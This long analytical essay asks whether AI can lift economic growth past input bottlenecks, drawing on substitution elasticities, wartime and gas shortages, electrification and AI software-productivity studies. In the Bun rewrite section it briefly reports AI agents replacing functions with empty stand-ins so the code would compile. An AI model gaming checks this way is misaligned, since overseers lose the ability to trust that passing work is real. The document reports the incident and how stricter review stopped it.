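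In Acemoglu's 2003 version, capital accumulates, labor does not, and σ is below 1. As Growiec describes it, the economy settles into a state where all further progress makes labor more productive. Output per worker keeps growing and capital's share of income stays constant. Labor remains the bottleneck, but research keeps raising how much can be produced with a given amount of it. This result depends on a precise assumption about how research in each area builds on past research, and Growiec points out that it fails under nearly any other assumption.

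Directed research also makes inputs easier to substitute. In the basic model of Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), an elasticity of substitution of σ becomes 1/(2 − σ) once research has adjusted, so 0.3 becomes 0.59 and 0.5 becomes 0.67. An elasticity that starts below 1 stays below 1, as it does in Growiec's theory.

The stability of capital's share therefore cannot settle whether long-run σ is 1. Jones's 2005 theory explains the stability with σ = 1, while Acemoglu's explains it with a lower σ and research aimed at labor. Jones's recent work with Tonetti explains it with a low σ and machines that keep taking over new tasks. All three theories fit the past reasonably well, but they imply very different outcomes if AI suddenly makes one input plentiful.

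### What AI would have to change

The claim that inputs substitute more easily as AI becomes more capable can mean that AI adds new methods, that it finds the right existing method sooner, or that it raises the elasticity of substitution (σ) itself. These have different consequences, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

New methods raise the ceiling by different amounts. Suppose AI finds improved versions of Methods 1 and 2 that each need half as much of the scarce input. The ceiling doubles from 500 to 1,000, and so does the amount of abundant input needed to reach it. If AI instead finds Method 3, the ceiling rises to 2,500, but reaching it takes 62,500 units of the abundant input. In Growiec's theory, research that improves all ideas has the same effect as a larger supply of the inputs and leaves σ unchanged.

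Faster search helps producers who are not yet using the best methods available. They may not know of a better method, or may need years to adapt it to their own plant and retrain their staff. An AI system that did this work quickly would shorten the lag between the short-run and the long-run response. The potential gain may be large. In an earlier version of their study, Caselli and Coleman (2000) found that poor countries are disproportionately likely to be inside the technology frontier, meaning that better methods exist than the ones they use. But Caselli and Coleman attribute differences between countries' frontiers to barriers to adoption, and some barriers have little to do with knowledge. When offices closed in 2020, many firms moved to remote work using software that they could have bought years before. Faster search also cannot raise output beyond what the best existing methods allow.

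Raising σ itself would require changing how quickly good methods become rare. If Growiec is right, a method made of many parts depends on its worst part, so better parts alone would not be enough. AI would have to produce designs that tolerate a bad part, or make extreme methods such as Method 4 much less rare. It might, because it could consider combinations that no human engineer has time to examine. But the historical estimates of σ are based on human invention, so they cannot show whether AI will succeed.

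Researchers could in principle use data to distinguish these effects. If AI is adding methods, firms should use less of the scarce input per unit of output even when its relative price has not changed. If AI is speeding up search, firms should respond to a price change sooner than before, but their eventual response should be no larger. If σ is higher, their eventual response to the same price change should be larger. In a study that followed firms for only a year or two, a quicker response could easily look like a larger one.

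### Large changes use up the easy substitutions

The strong results for long-run substitution assume that producers can always switch to another method. Producers will normally make the cheapest substitutions first, so each further unit of the scarce input they save costs more. σ can therefore fall as they substitute further, even if it was high when economists measured it.

In the two-method example, one scarce unit is always worth five abundant ones between 100 and 2,500 abundant units. An economist who watched producers go from 1 abundant unit per scarce unit to 25, with no change in relative prices, would conclude that σ was infinite. But beyond 2,500 units, σ drops to zero. An economist who looked at output instead would underestimate the ceiling. The rise from 100 to 167 exactly fits a CES formula with equal weights and σ = 0.5, which implies a ceiling of 200 when the true ceiling is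 500.

Something similar can happen across products. If AI makes some kinds of work very cheap, customers will buy more of the products that use a lot of that work. They might replace some in-person lessons with online ones. While this continues, σ for the whole economy can be high, because it mainly reflects customers' willingness to switch. But an online lesson may still need some human work, perhaps from a teacher who helps when the software confuses a student. After customers have done most of their switching, σ for the whole economy falls toward the lower value inside each industry. It can start near 10 and end below 1.

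The speed of the change matters as well as its size, because new methods may arrive during the change and keep σ up. The evidence on skilled workers covers very large differences. Relative to unskilled labor, skilled labor is 4 to 27 times as abundant in the United States as in the typical poor country, and Hendricks and Schoellman still find a high elasticity. But those differences built up over generations, which gave firms time to change their methods and industries time to grow or shrink. A thousandfold increase in cheap cognitive work within a decade would be larger and much faster.

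Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, are more optimistic about growth than most economists. They estimate about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but they warn against much confidence in that estimate, partly because it requires extrapolating economic models beyond their tested range. The same caution applies to forecasts of a low ceiling on growth.

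## What happened when an essential input was cut off

Sudden shortages show how much production depends on an input. Wars and embargoes have sometimes cut off goods that experts had called indispensable. In several well-documented cases, output fell much less than the experts had predicted, but in others the shortage stopped production.

### The ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt

In 1943, American air planners looked for an industry whose destruction would bring down the rest of German arms production. One candidate was ball bearings, which let the moving parts of engines, guns and vehicles turn with little friction. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found from German records that about half of Germany's output came from plants around Schweinfurt. Before a raid in October 1943, commanders told their crews that success might shorten the war by six months, according to *Mission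 8*, a wartime news report. Arthur Harris, who led the British bombers, dismissed bearings and other bottlenecks as "panacea targets", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Cost of Schweinfurt*.

About 200 American bombers first attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, 1943. In September, the city produced 35% of its earlier output, so Germany was losing roughly a third of its production. At one plant, monthly output of balls fell from 140 tons in July to 50 in September and did not start to rise until November, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. A second raid on October 14 again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return to Schweinfurt for four months.

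The Germans coped in several ways:

- They drew on large stocks of bearings.
- They redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could.
- They looked for more bearings in Sweden and Switzerland. Direct exports from Sweden made up about a tenth of Germany's wartime supply.
- They repaired the plants and spread production over more sites. The machine tools had suffered much less than the buildings around them.

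Bearing production was back to its old level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production. EUCMH's *Other Industries* (2022), a page on a military history website, reproduces an interview in which the aircraft designer Willy Messerschmitt says his company never lacked bearings.

Only redesigning equipment routed around the bottleneck. Stocks delayed the shortage, and imports and repairs restored the supply. The Survey does not estimate how much each contributed, so Schweinfurt is weaker evidence than it first appears that redesign can overcome a bottleneck.

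The bearing shortage may have reduced arms production even though no effect was measured. German arms production had been rising fast but stopped growing between the summer of 1943 and early 1944, when bearings were scarcest. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, attributes much of this pause to a slowdown in aircraft production, which followed the loss of an aluminum plant and the dispersal of aircraft factories. He points out that nobody has built a model of the German war economy that could be used to estimate what it would have produced without a given raid. According to the official history, German industry also lost as much output by reorganizing to work around the damage as it did directly from the early bombing.

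Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, told interrogators in July 1945 that destroying the bearing industry would have halted arms production within four months. Harrison doubts the factual basis of some of Speer's other claims about bombing, and this one may also be unreliable. But it does not contradict what happened, because Germany lost only part of the industry and had time to recover, while Speer was describing the loss of all of it in raids too close together to allow rebuilding.

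### Olson's argument that few goods are indispensable

In a 1962 article, the economist Mancur Olson used the Schweinfurt raids to criticize planners who chose targets with models in which every product needs fixed amounts of every input, which rules out substitution. Before the raids, Germany had used many ball bearings where plain bearings, in which a shaft turns in a smooth sleeve, would have worked. It could therefore lose many ball bearings and still supply the machines that needed them.

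He extended the argument in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963). A VoxEU column on his work explains his view that uses can be essential, but goods seldom are. People in a rich country use food to stay alive, but also to make cakes and fatten cattle. When food becomes scarce, they can give up the least valuable uses first. The loss from a one-tenth cut in supply is then close to the value of those uses, even though nobody could survive without the rest.

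Britain was his main example. Before the Second World War, it imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942, German submarines had helped cut food imports to half of what they had been in the first months of the war. People still ate roughly the same number of calories per day, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Britain had coped similarly in the First World War, by shifting from meat and sugar to bread and potatoes.

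Olson's argument applies only if the country is rich enough to have many inessential uses to give up and the loss is partial. Both conditions matter for AI. He explains why producers can usually save some of a scarce input, but not whether they can keep finding further savings, as growth past a bottleneck would require.

### Oil, railways and car chips

Olson's own example of a shortage that went too far was German oil. Synthetic fuel plants, which mostly made fuel from coal, were Germany's only source of aviation gasoline. The plants were producing 316,000 tons of oil products a month when the Allies began bombing them in May 1944. Output fell to 107,000 tons in June and 17,000 in September. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repair and disperse the plants. Workers at Leuna, the largest, had it partly running again about ten days after the first raid, but the bombers kept coming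 back, and the plant averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war.

Stocks covered the gap for about six months. After that, the army lost tanks because they had no fuel, and the air force, which had already shortened pilot training, cut it again. The same plants supplied much of Germany's nitrogen, which went into both fertilizer and explosives. Officials first kept explosives production supplied by taking nitrogen from farms. By the end of 1944, there was little left to take, and factories were adding rock salt to shells to make up for the missing explosives.

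Harrison doubts that oil is a true exception to Olson's principle. Germany had already made one substitution when it built the synthetic plants to replace imported oil, and its remaining fuel was unusually valuable. He also reports that British investigators thought bombing the railways contributed more to the eventual fuel shortage than bombing the oil plants.

The railways are the clearest case of collapse. The British team compared 31 railway districts and found that from August 1944, freight fell steeply in the 23 that the Allies bombed and held up in the others. Arms production fell a month or two after freight did. The evidence connecting the two declines is only about ten months of data from a time when much else in Germany was also failing, but there is a plausible mechanism. Trains carried the coal on which German industry depended, and *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*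 (Mierzejewski, 2017) puts that dependence at the center of its account. Trains also carried whatever a factory might have used in place of a missing part, so losing the railways cut off many workarounds at once.

The car industry had a milder version of this problem in 2021. Carmakers had canceled chip orders in early 2020 because they expected a long slump, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies. Car sales recovered within months. In January 2021, the consulting firm AlixPartners expected the chip shortage to cost carmakers $61 billion in revenue that year. By September, it had raised its estimate to $210 billion and 7.7 million lost vehicles, about 9% of the cars the world would otherwise have made. The chips in a typical car cost only a few hundred dollars. The early forecasts of the damage were too low, whereas the planners at Schweinfurt had overestimated the damage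 a shortage would do.

As Olson would have predicted, carmakers gave the available chips to their most profitable models and sold some cars without features such as heated seats. But they could not drop the chips that controlled engines and brakes. They had to test any replacement before they could trust it, and new chip factories take years to build.

Tesla did much better. It rewrote its software to run on chips it could still buy, and delivered 87% more cars in 2021 than in 2020. Part of this growth came from a new factory, but the workaround clearly helped. Other carmakers relied more on suppliers for their electronics and could not make such changes as quickly. AI could probably speed up rewriting and checking software, but speeding up the construction of a chip factory would be harder.

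### Germany's loss of Russian gas

Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Economists and industrialists disagreed about what would happen if the gas stopped. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that an immediate stop could destroy the German economy. His industry made a weak-links argument: chemical plants use gas as both fuel and raw material, and nearly every other industry uses their products, so closing these plants would close others in a cascade.

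Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors disagreed, forecasting in March 2022 that stopping Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by between 0.5% and 3%. The two sides differed mostly over how much substitution was possible. The table uses the CES formula for an input with a weight of 1%, which is close to the share of gas in the German economy at the time. The last column shows the maximum output, as a multiple of its starting level, if the gas supply never grows.

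| σ | Output lost if supply falls 20% | Output lost if supply falls 30% | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | none |

With no substitution, the whole economy shrinks in proportion to its gas supply, as in the industry's cascade scenario. An elasticity of substitution of only 0.1 avoids more than 90% of that loss, so Bachmann and his co-authors did not need to assume that gas was easy to replace.

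Russia reduced deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Germany had a mild recession and then stagnated. Two of the forecasters, Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick, reviewed the outcome with Georg Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). They were judging their own prediction, but the main facts are not in much doubt. Several things kept the damage down:

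- **Other suppliers.** Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries, including Norway. It also opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022.
- **Lower use.** Gas consumption fell by about 20%, with a drop of 26% in industry and 17% in households. Some companies switched to other fuels or bought gas-intensive materials such as ammonia from abroad.
- **Mild weather.** A warm winter reduced the need for heating. It was probably not decisive, because German gas stores were still more than 60% full at the end of March 2023.
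- **Less production.** Some of industry's savings came from making less. Output fell sharply in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, while industrial production as a whole fell only slightly.

The gas cutoff did not set off a cascade of shutdowns through supply chains, because factories that used German chemicals could often import them instead. Substitution in production accounted for only part of the 20% fall in gas use. The rest came from plant closures, warm weather and people heating their homes less.

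Germany also faced an easier test than the forecasters had described. They had considered an immediate stop in the spring, but Germany had until the end of August to fill its stores. The government also spent heavily to help households and firms with their energy bills. The estimated loss also depends on the baseline. Tom Krebs and Isabella Weber, who compare German output with its earlier path, argue that the loss was much larger than the mild recession suggests.

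Germany's case is a poor guide to worldwide bottlenecks because Germany could import liquefied gas by outbidding poorer countries. Part of the shortage moved abroad, as Pakistan and Bangladesh struggled to buy enough gas at 2022 prices and both had power cuts. If AI makes an input scarce everywhere at once, there will be no other country to import it from.

### Why surviving a shortage does not rule out a ceiling

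A small loss of output during a gas shortage doesn't show that gas won't limit long-run growth. In the gas table, an economy with σ at 0.1 loses only 0.7% of its output when it loses a fifth of its gas. But if its gas supply never grows, its output can never double.

As in studies of labor and capital, the mix of inputs changed only slightly. When Germany lost a fifth of its gas, it had 25% more of everything else per unit of gas. When it lost a third of its bearing production, it had at most 50% more of everything else per new bearing. By contrast, AI might multiply the supply of some kinds of work a thousandfold while other inputs stay nearly fixed.

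Germany had months to respond to each loss, while firms facing a permanent bottleneck would have years to develop new methods, which should make substitution easier. But people tolerate hardships in an emergency that they might not accept permanently. Harrison finds that Germany protected arms production from bombing largely by shifting the burden to civilians. The shortages are therefore good evidence against the claim that production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, but they cannot show whether the elasticity of substitution, σ, would stay above or below 1 during a much larger change.

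### Remote work in 2020

When about a third of the American workforce moved online in the spring of 2020, during the pandemic, remote work became more plentiful relative to in-person work. In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used this shift to estimate how AI could affect economic growth if it could do only remote work.

He first used a language model, GPT-4o, to identify which tasks people could do remotely, and the share came to about 34%. He then fitted a CES formula to American data from 2008 onward, in which most of the useful variation came from the pandemic. This gave an elasticity between remote and in-person work of about 12, and he used 10 for his optimistic case. A remote workforce 1,000 times as large would then multiply output by about 300. In his pessimistic case, the elasticity is 0.5 and the same increase multiplies output by only 1.5 to 3, depending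 on how many people move from remote to in-person work. If nobody moves, the limit is about 1.5, which is 1 divided by in-person work's weight of 0.66.

The pandemic is weak evidence for an elasticity of 10. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so we can infer little from them about the tasks that stayed in person. Government support also held up spending, which made the economy look more adaptable than it was. When an accountant took her laptop home, the data showed more remote work and less in-person work, although she was doing the same job. The effect of a thousandfold increase in remote labor would depend instead on how far extra remote work, such as accounting, can make up for a shortage of in-person work, such as bricklaying.

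The pessimistic figure has little support either. Barnett took 0.5 from a study of inflation policy in developing countries, where it represents how readily people switch between food and other goods. It seems that the value was chosen mostly by intuition. Some estimates of how easily American industries substitute one purchased input for another are much closer to zero.

Even if σ was 10 in 2020, it could fall during a thousandfold increase as customers finish switching between products. A reply to Barnett illustrates this with a model of two industries, accounting and bricklaying, which each use both remote and in-person work and can barely substitute one for the other. In one version, accounting needs very little in-person work, and output grows about 50-fold before it stalls. In another, in-person work has a weight of a quarter in accounting, and output stalls at 2.3 times its starting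 level. Both versions start with an elasticity of about 10 and with remote work at 34% of the economy, so they match Barnett's starting point equally well.

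## Reorganizing work around cheap AI labor

A new input can be available for decades before it raises output much, because firms first have to redesign processes built around the old one. The best-known case is the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, and the first factories installed motors soon afterward. In 1899, motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920 and 78% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

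Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. One engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building. Machines had to be placed where the shafts could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

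Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy, but power was only a few percent of a typical manufacturer's costs. Later, owners used several motors, each driving a short shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, which became standard only after the First World War. Owners could then build lighter, single-story factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and stop one machine for repair without stopping the others.

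In the 1920s, about forty years after the power station, productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David estimated that the spread of motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration. This is a correlation across industries, and factories were changing in other ways too, but the timing fits.

### Which delays AI could shorten

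Much of the delay made sense. A steam-powered factory that still worked was worth keeping, so motors spread first in growing industries that needed new plants anyway, such as tobacco and electrical machinery. Electricity became cheap only as utilities built large power stations and extended their networks. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design factories around motors, largely by trial and error.

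AI could probably shorten the learning most, because it could design a layout for a particular plant and share what other firms had discovered. It could do less about power stations, which take years to build, or about old factories that still make money. An owner scraps a working plant when the savings from a new one cover the cost of building it. Better designs would make that happen sooner, but some of the delay would remain.

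Software firms have no shafts or buildings to replace, and they have adjusted much faster. At the company whose technology chief wanted twice as many pull requests, He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI. In a second estimate, which follows developers month by month, output reached 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and double after nine. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the gain in older projects could be due to chance. Newer projects also use more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the pattern resembles electrification, where new plants led the way.

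### Checking once at the end of a run of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of reorganization to AI. It treats production as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and then check the result. The firm can also have AI do several adjacent steps in one run, called a chain, and have a person check only the last step's output.

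Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose she always defines the question and presents the report herself, taking an hour for each. By hand, finding the data takes one hour, the analysis three and the report three. If she uses AI instead, each attempt costs her an hour of giving instructions and checking. The AI succeeds at each step with probability q, and she repeats the attempt until it works. A single step then takes her 1/q hours on average. A chain of three steps takes

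1/(q × q × q) hours

because all three have to go right in the same attempt. The table gives her hours on the three middle steps, which take seven hours by hand. In the two arrangements where AI does only the analysis and the report, she finds the data herself.

| AI's success rate per step | Analysis and report, each checked | Analysis and report, one check | All three steps, one check |
|---|---|---|---|
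| 30% | 7.7 | 12.1 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At 30% reliability, AI is no use to her, so an improvement from 10% to 30% would change nothing. As it becomes more reliable, it works best to give it longer and longer chains of tasks. Even a nearly perfect AI would leave her with three hours of work if she kept checking the analysis and the report separately, but one hour if she checked them together.

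Chaining can also make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does faster by hand. At a success rate of 90%, finding the data takes her 1.1 hours with AI and one hour by hand, so she would do that step by hand if it stood alone. But adding it to the chain cuts her total time from 2.2 hours to 1.4, because it removes an hour of her work without adding a check.

One difficult step can make the whole chain not worth running. If AI succeeded at the analysis only 20% of the time and at the other steps 90% of the time, the chain would take 6.2 hours. Finding the data and building the analysis by hand, then letting AI draft the report, would take her only 5.1 hours. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author, makes this point to Burnham in *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* and compares lecturers with tutors. Lecturers prepare in advance, so AI can do much of the preparation in one run.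 Tutors alternate between preparing and responding throughout a lesson, which breaks the work into short pieces.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model with data on which occupational tasks people give to Anthropic's AI, Claude. The steps that AI does tend to be next to each other. People use AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered. Similar steps in different occupations are more likely to go to AI where it also does the neighboring steps. This is reasonable evidence about where people use AI, although a language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation. The test did not measure whether chaining raised anyone's output.

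The saving also depends on the model's strong assumption that a person who checks the final report will recognize any failure, and will need no more time to do so when AI has also found the data. In practice, a report based on the wrong data may read just as well as a correct one. Dropping the intermediate checks is safe only if early mistakes are visible in the final report or something else catches them.

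### Automating part of a workflow

Partial automation can also disappoint because people often learn something from one task that helps them with the next. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) shows that this can make automating the first few tasks nearly worthless. He calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects a workflow.

Suppose a financial adviser does four tasks for each client: collecting records, working out taxes, choosing investments and explaining the plan. Each takes an hour if she does all four herself. For every task she hands to a machine, each task she keeps takes half an hour longer, because she knows the client's affairs less well.

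If a machine can do one of the four tasks and she hands it over, the other three take her an hour and a half each. That is 4.5 hours per client instead of 4, so she keeps doing all four herself. If machines can do two, she spends 4 hours per client either way. If they can do three, she spends 2.5 hours on the remaining task and can serve 16 clients in a 40-hour week instead of 10. If they do all four, her time no longer limits the number of clients. Trammell adds that the gain is even larger if machines also learn by doing and can handle a wider range of tasks than any one person.

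The half hour is invented, and the result depends on it. If she lost only a quarter of an hour per task, the first machine would already save her time. How much people learn from neighboring tasks probably varies a lot between jobs.

Code review may be an example of this effect, since people who no longer write code may find it harder to judge. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for their size. Those labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging, but developers may have given AI the more complicated changes.

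Both models predict weak results at first, so they are hard to test with early data. A firm that gains little from AI may be just short of the point where reorganizing becomes worthwhile, or it may face a bottleneck that no reorganization will remove. Software is the best place to tell these cases apart, because AI has changed software work more than most work and programmers' tools record nearly every stage of it.

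### More code than releases

At the company studied by He et al., the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. In a stricter comparison with colleagues in the same month, the increase attributed to AI was 1.46-fold. Developers had a target to meet, but they do not seem to have met it by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

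He and colleagues report that reversed changes fell slightly and the merge rate was essentially flat. But the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that never merged grew by two-thirds. AI was probably not the direct cause, since pull requests labeled as AI-written merged about as often as others. Spending on the company's main AI coding tool also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

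After a pull request is merged, the code must still pass through later stages before it becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through these later stages. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

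| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of earlier output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the difference to the human effort that each stage needs. They estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, is 0.25. If these two inputs have equal weights, unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

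Part of the difference may come from counting different things. A team that releases a new version every month will still make twelve releases a year if each contains twice as many features. Lines of code can instead overstate output, because AI may write more of them than a task needs. The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 therefore probably exaggerates the bottleneck, though counting is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

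The estimated elasticity of 0.25 also describes workflows in which people still do much of the checking. In the model, each hour of review lets through a fixed amount of AI output. If review became faster, or AI could take over the later stages too, more of the extra code would reach users. The estimate is therefore unlikely to hold for firms that have rebuilt the process.

### Less human review

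Some developers have loosened the constraint by reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, the same as before AI agents came into use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of AI agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so some of their gap with other developers predates the agents. In projects active throughout the period, their rate fell only to about 40%.

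Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If reviewers were concentrating on the riskiest changes, one would expect the opposite.

It is less clear whether AI-written code takes reviewers longer. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than human ones, though those from most of the agents drew more comments. He et al. found slower merging. The faster merging may be due to agents receiving smaller and better-defined jobs, which He et al. partly adjust for in their comparison.

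### What did the checking when AI rewrote Bun

In May 2026, one engineer supervised AI agents as they rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and the rewrite cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. If so, the rewrite took roughly a hundredth of the human time, not counting work done since.

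He could not have read a million new lines of code in 11 days. Several other checks took the place of a full reading:

- Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The tests were in another language, TypeScript, so the new version could run them unchanged. It had to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner says that he skipped or deleted none.
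- Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many kinds of mistake. At one stage it listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents then worked through.
- At least two AI reviewers examined each change. They could not see the reasoning of the AI that wrote it, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
- Sumner spent three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude, watched the agents' output, read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and confirmed that the tests were really running.

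When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner changed their instructions instead of fixing the code himself. At one point, the agents got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He gave the reviewers a stricter rule, and the problem stopped within hours.

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) says the test suite was crucial in making the rewrite possible, and the mistakes that the tests missed support his view. Sumner knows of 19 things the rewrite broke, all since fixed. In one case, code ran in test builds but Rust left it out of the finished program. In another, the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

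Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so he has an interest in the result. Outside evidence supports part of his account. Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which has used the new Bun since June. But on July 19, more than two months after the merge, Willison noted that the new version was still available only in the channel for early testers, not as a regular release. In the meantime, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began testing Bun's parsers with huge numbers of generated inputs. Getting to a regular release took much longer than the 11 days spent writing the code and passing the tests.

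### Why cheap verification matters

Bun's developers automated some of the review and dropped some, but much of the human judgment had come earlier, when people spent years deciding what Bun should do and recording it in tests. Because a translation should leave a program's behavior unchanged, Sumner could reuse all of that work with almost no extra effort. At He and colleagues' company, AI tools took over many of the checks, and people approved more changes without comment. Some open-source projects seem to have dropped review without replacing it. Of these cases, only the Bun rewrite had a detailed and independent standard of correctness.

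The data scientist's chain shows how much time such a standard can save. At a success rate of 50% per step, the AI needs eight attempts on average to get all three steps right, and she spends an hour on each attempt. If automatic tests rejected the seven failures, she would spend only one hour in total. Without the tests, she would need a nearly perfect AI to save that much time. If the tests missed half of the failures, she would spend 4.5 hours. With good tests, even an unreliable AI can save a lot of human time, as long as computing power for the failed attempts is cheap.

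A translation is close to the best case. No existing test describes how a new feature should behave, so someone has to decide. AI can write the tests, but if it has misunderstood what users want, its code can pass them and still be wrong. Much work outside software has no quick test. It may take years to learn whether a hiring decision or an investment was good, and in some fields the law requires a person to sign off.

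Even when checking is cheap, developers still need to find users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined the Apple, Google and Chrome app stores and the download site SourceForge. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and there is not yet enough data to separate these explanations. Better AI could improve the apps, but it would not give people more time to try them.

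## Choosing new methods for a whole industrial economy

Factories that make machines for other factories have customers for as long as industry keeps expanding, while makers of new apps can run short of users. Some people therefore expect AI to speed up growth in heavy industry even if other sectors resist automation. The usual objection assumes that every sector has to grow in step. In that case, if AI automates 80% of the economy and the rest cannot expand, total output can rise at most fivefold, or 1/(1 − 0.8).

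A manufacturing engineer argued in January 2026 that a group of industries can grow by itself if it needs little from the others. On this view, the economy is a network of industries that supply one another, not a pipeline that everything passes through. The engineer's example is a core of automated mines, smelters and machine shops. Robots don't need health care, child care or housing, so this core could grow even if hospitals stayed as they are and San Francisco still built few homes. It would buy the few things it couldn't make, such as computer chips, from the rest of the economy.

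A critic replied that the network is too densely connected for the core to separate from the rest of the economy. Almost every industry needs steel, concrete and copper wire, or buys from another industry that does. The core would have to make nearly all of these staples at competitive prices, which would require most of a large country's industries. The engineer accepted that the core would be very big, but pointed out that most manufacturing today makes consumer goods, which the core could leave out.

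The core is probably as large as the critic says, but its output can still grow. Steel limits the output of machinery only if steelmaking cannot expand too. Dense connections become a problem when one staple depends on something that stays scarce, because the shortage then reaches almost every other industry. If copper mining still needed skilled people, for example, a shortage of them could limit production of nearly everything that uses electricity.

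Production once depended heavily on land. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a growth model fitted to data on the Industrial Revolution. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly from 1750, which should have made land scarcer and raised rents. But rents stayed almost flat, so production must have come to depend less on land, most likely because coal and steam power replaced energy from fields and forests. The economy took generations to get around this bottleneck.

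### How fast machines can make more machines

Whether a densely connected industrial economy can grow quickly is partly a matter of arithmetic. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaking organization Coefficient Giving, does the calculation in a series of posts. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a dollar's worth of aluminum. Other official data cover the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

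The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. For example, an economy might have only machines and steel. In a year, one machine can either build another machine, using two tons of steel, or make three tons of steel. With 100 machines, the best split is 60 building machines and 40 making steel, because the 40 produce the 120 tons the 60 need. If ten machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 50, a rate of 0.5 a year. Any other split gives slower growth. An economy growing steadily at rate g doubles every 0.69/g years, so this one doubles about every 17 months.

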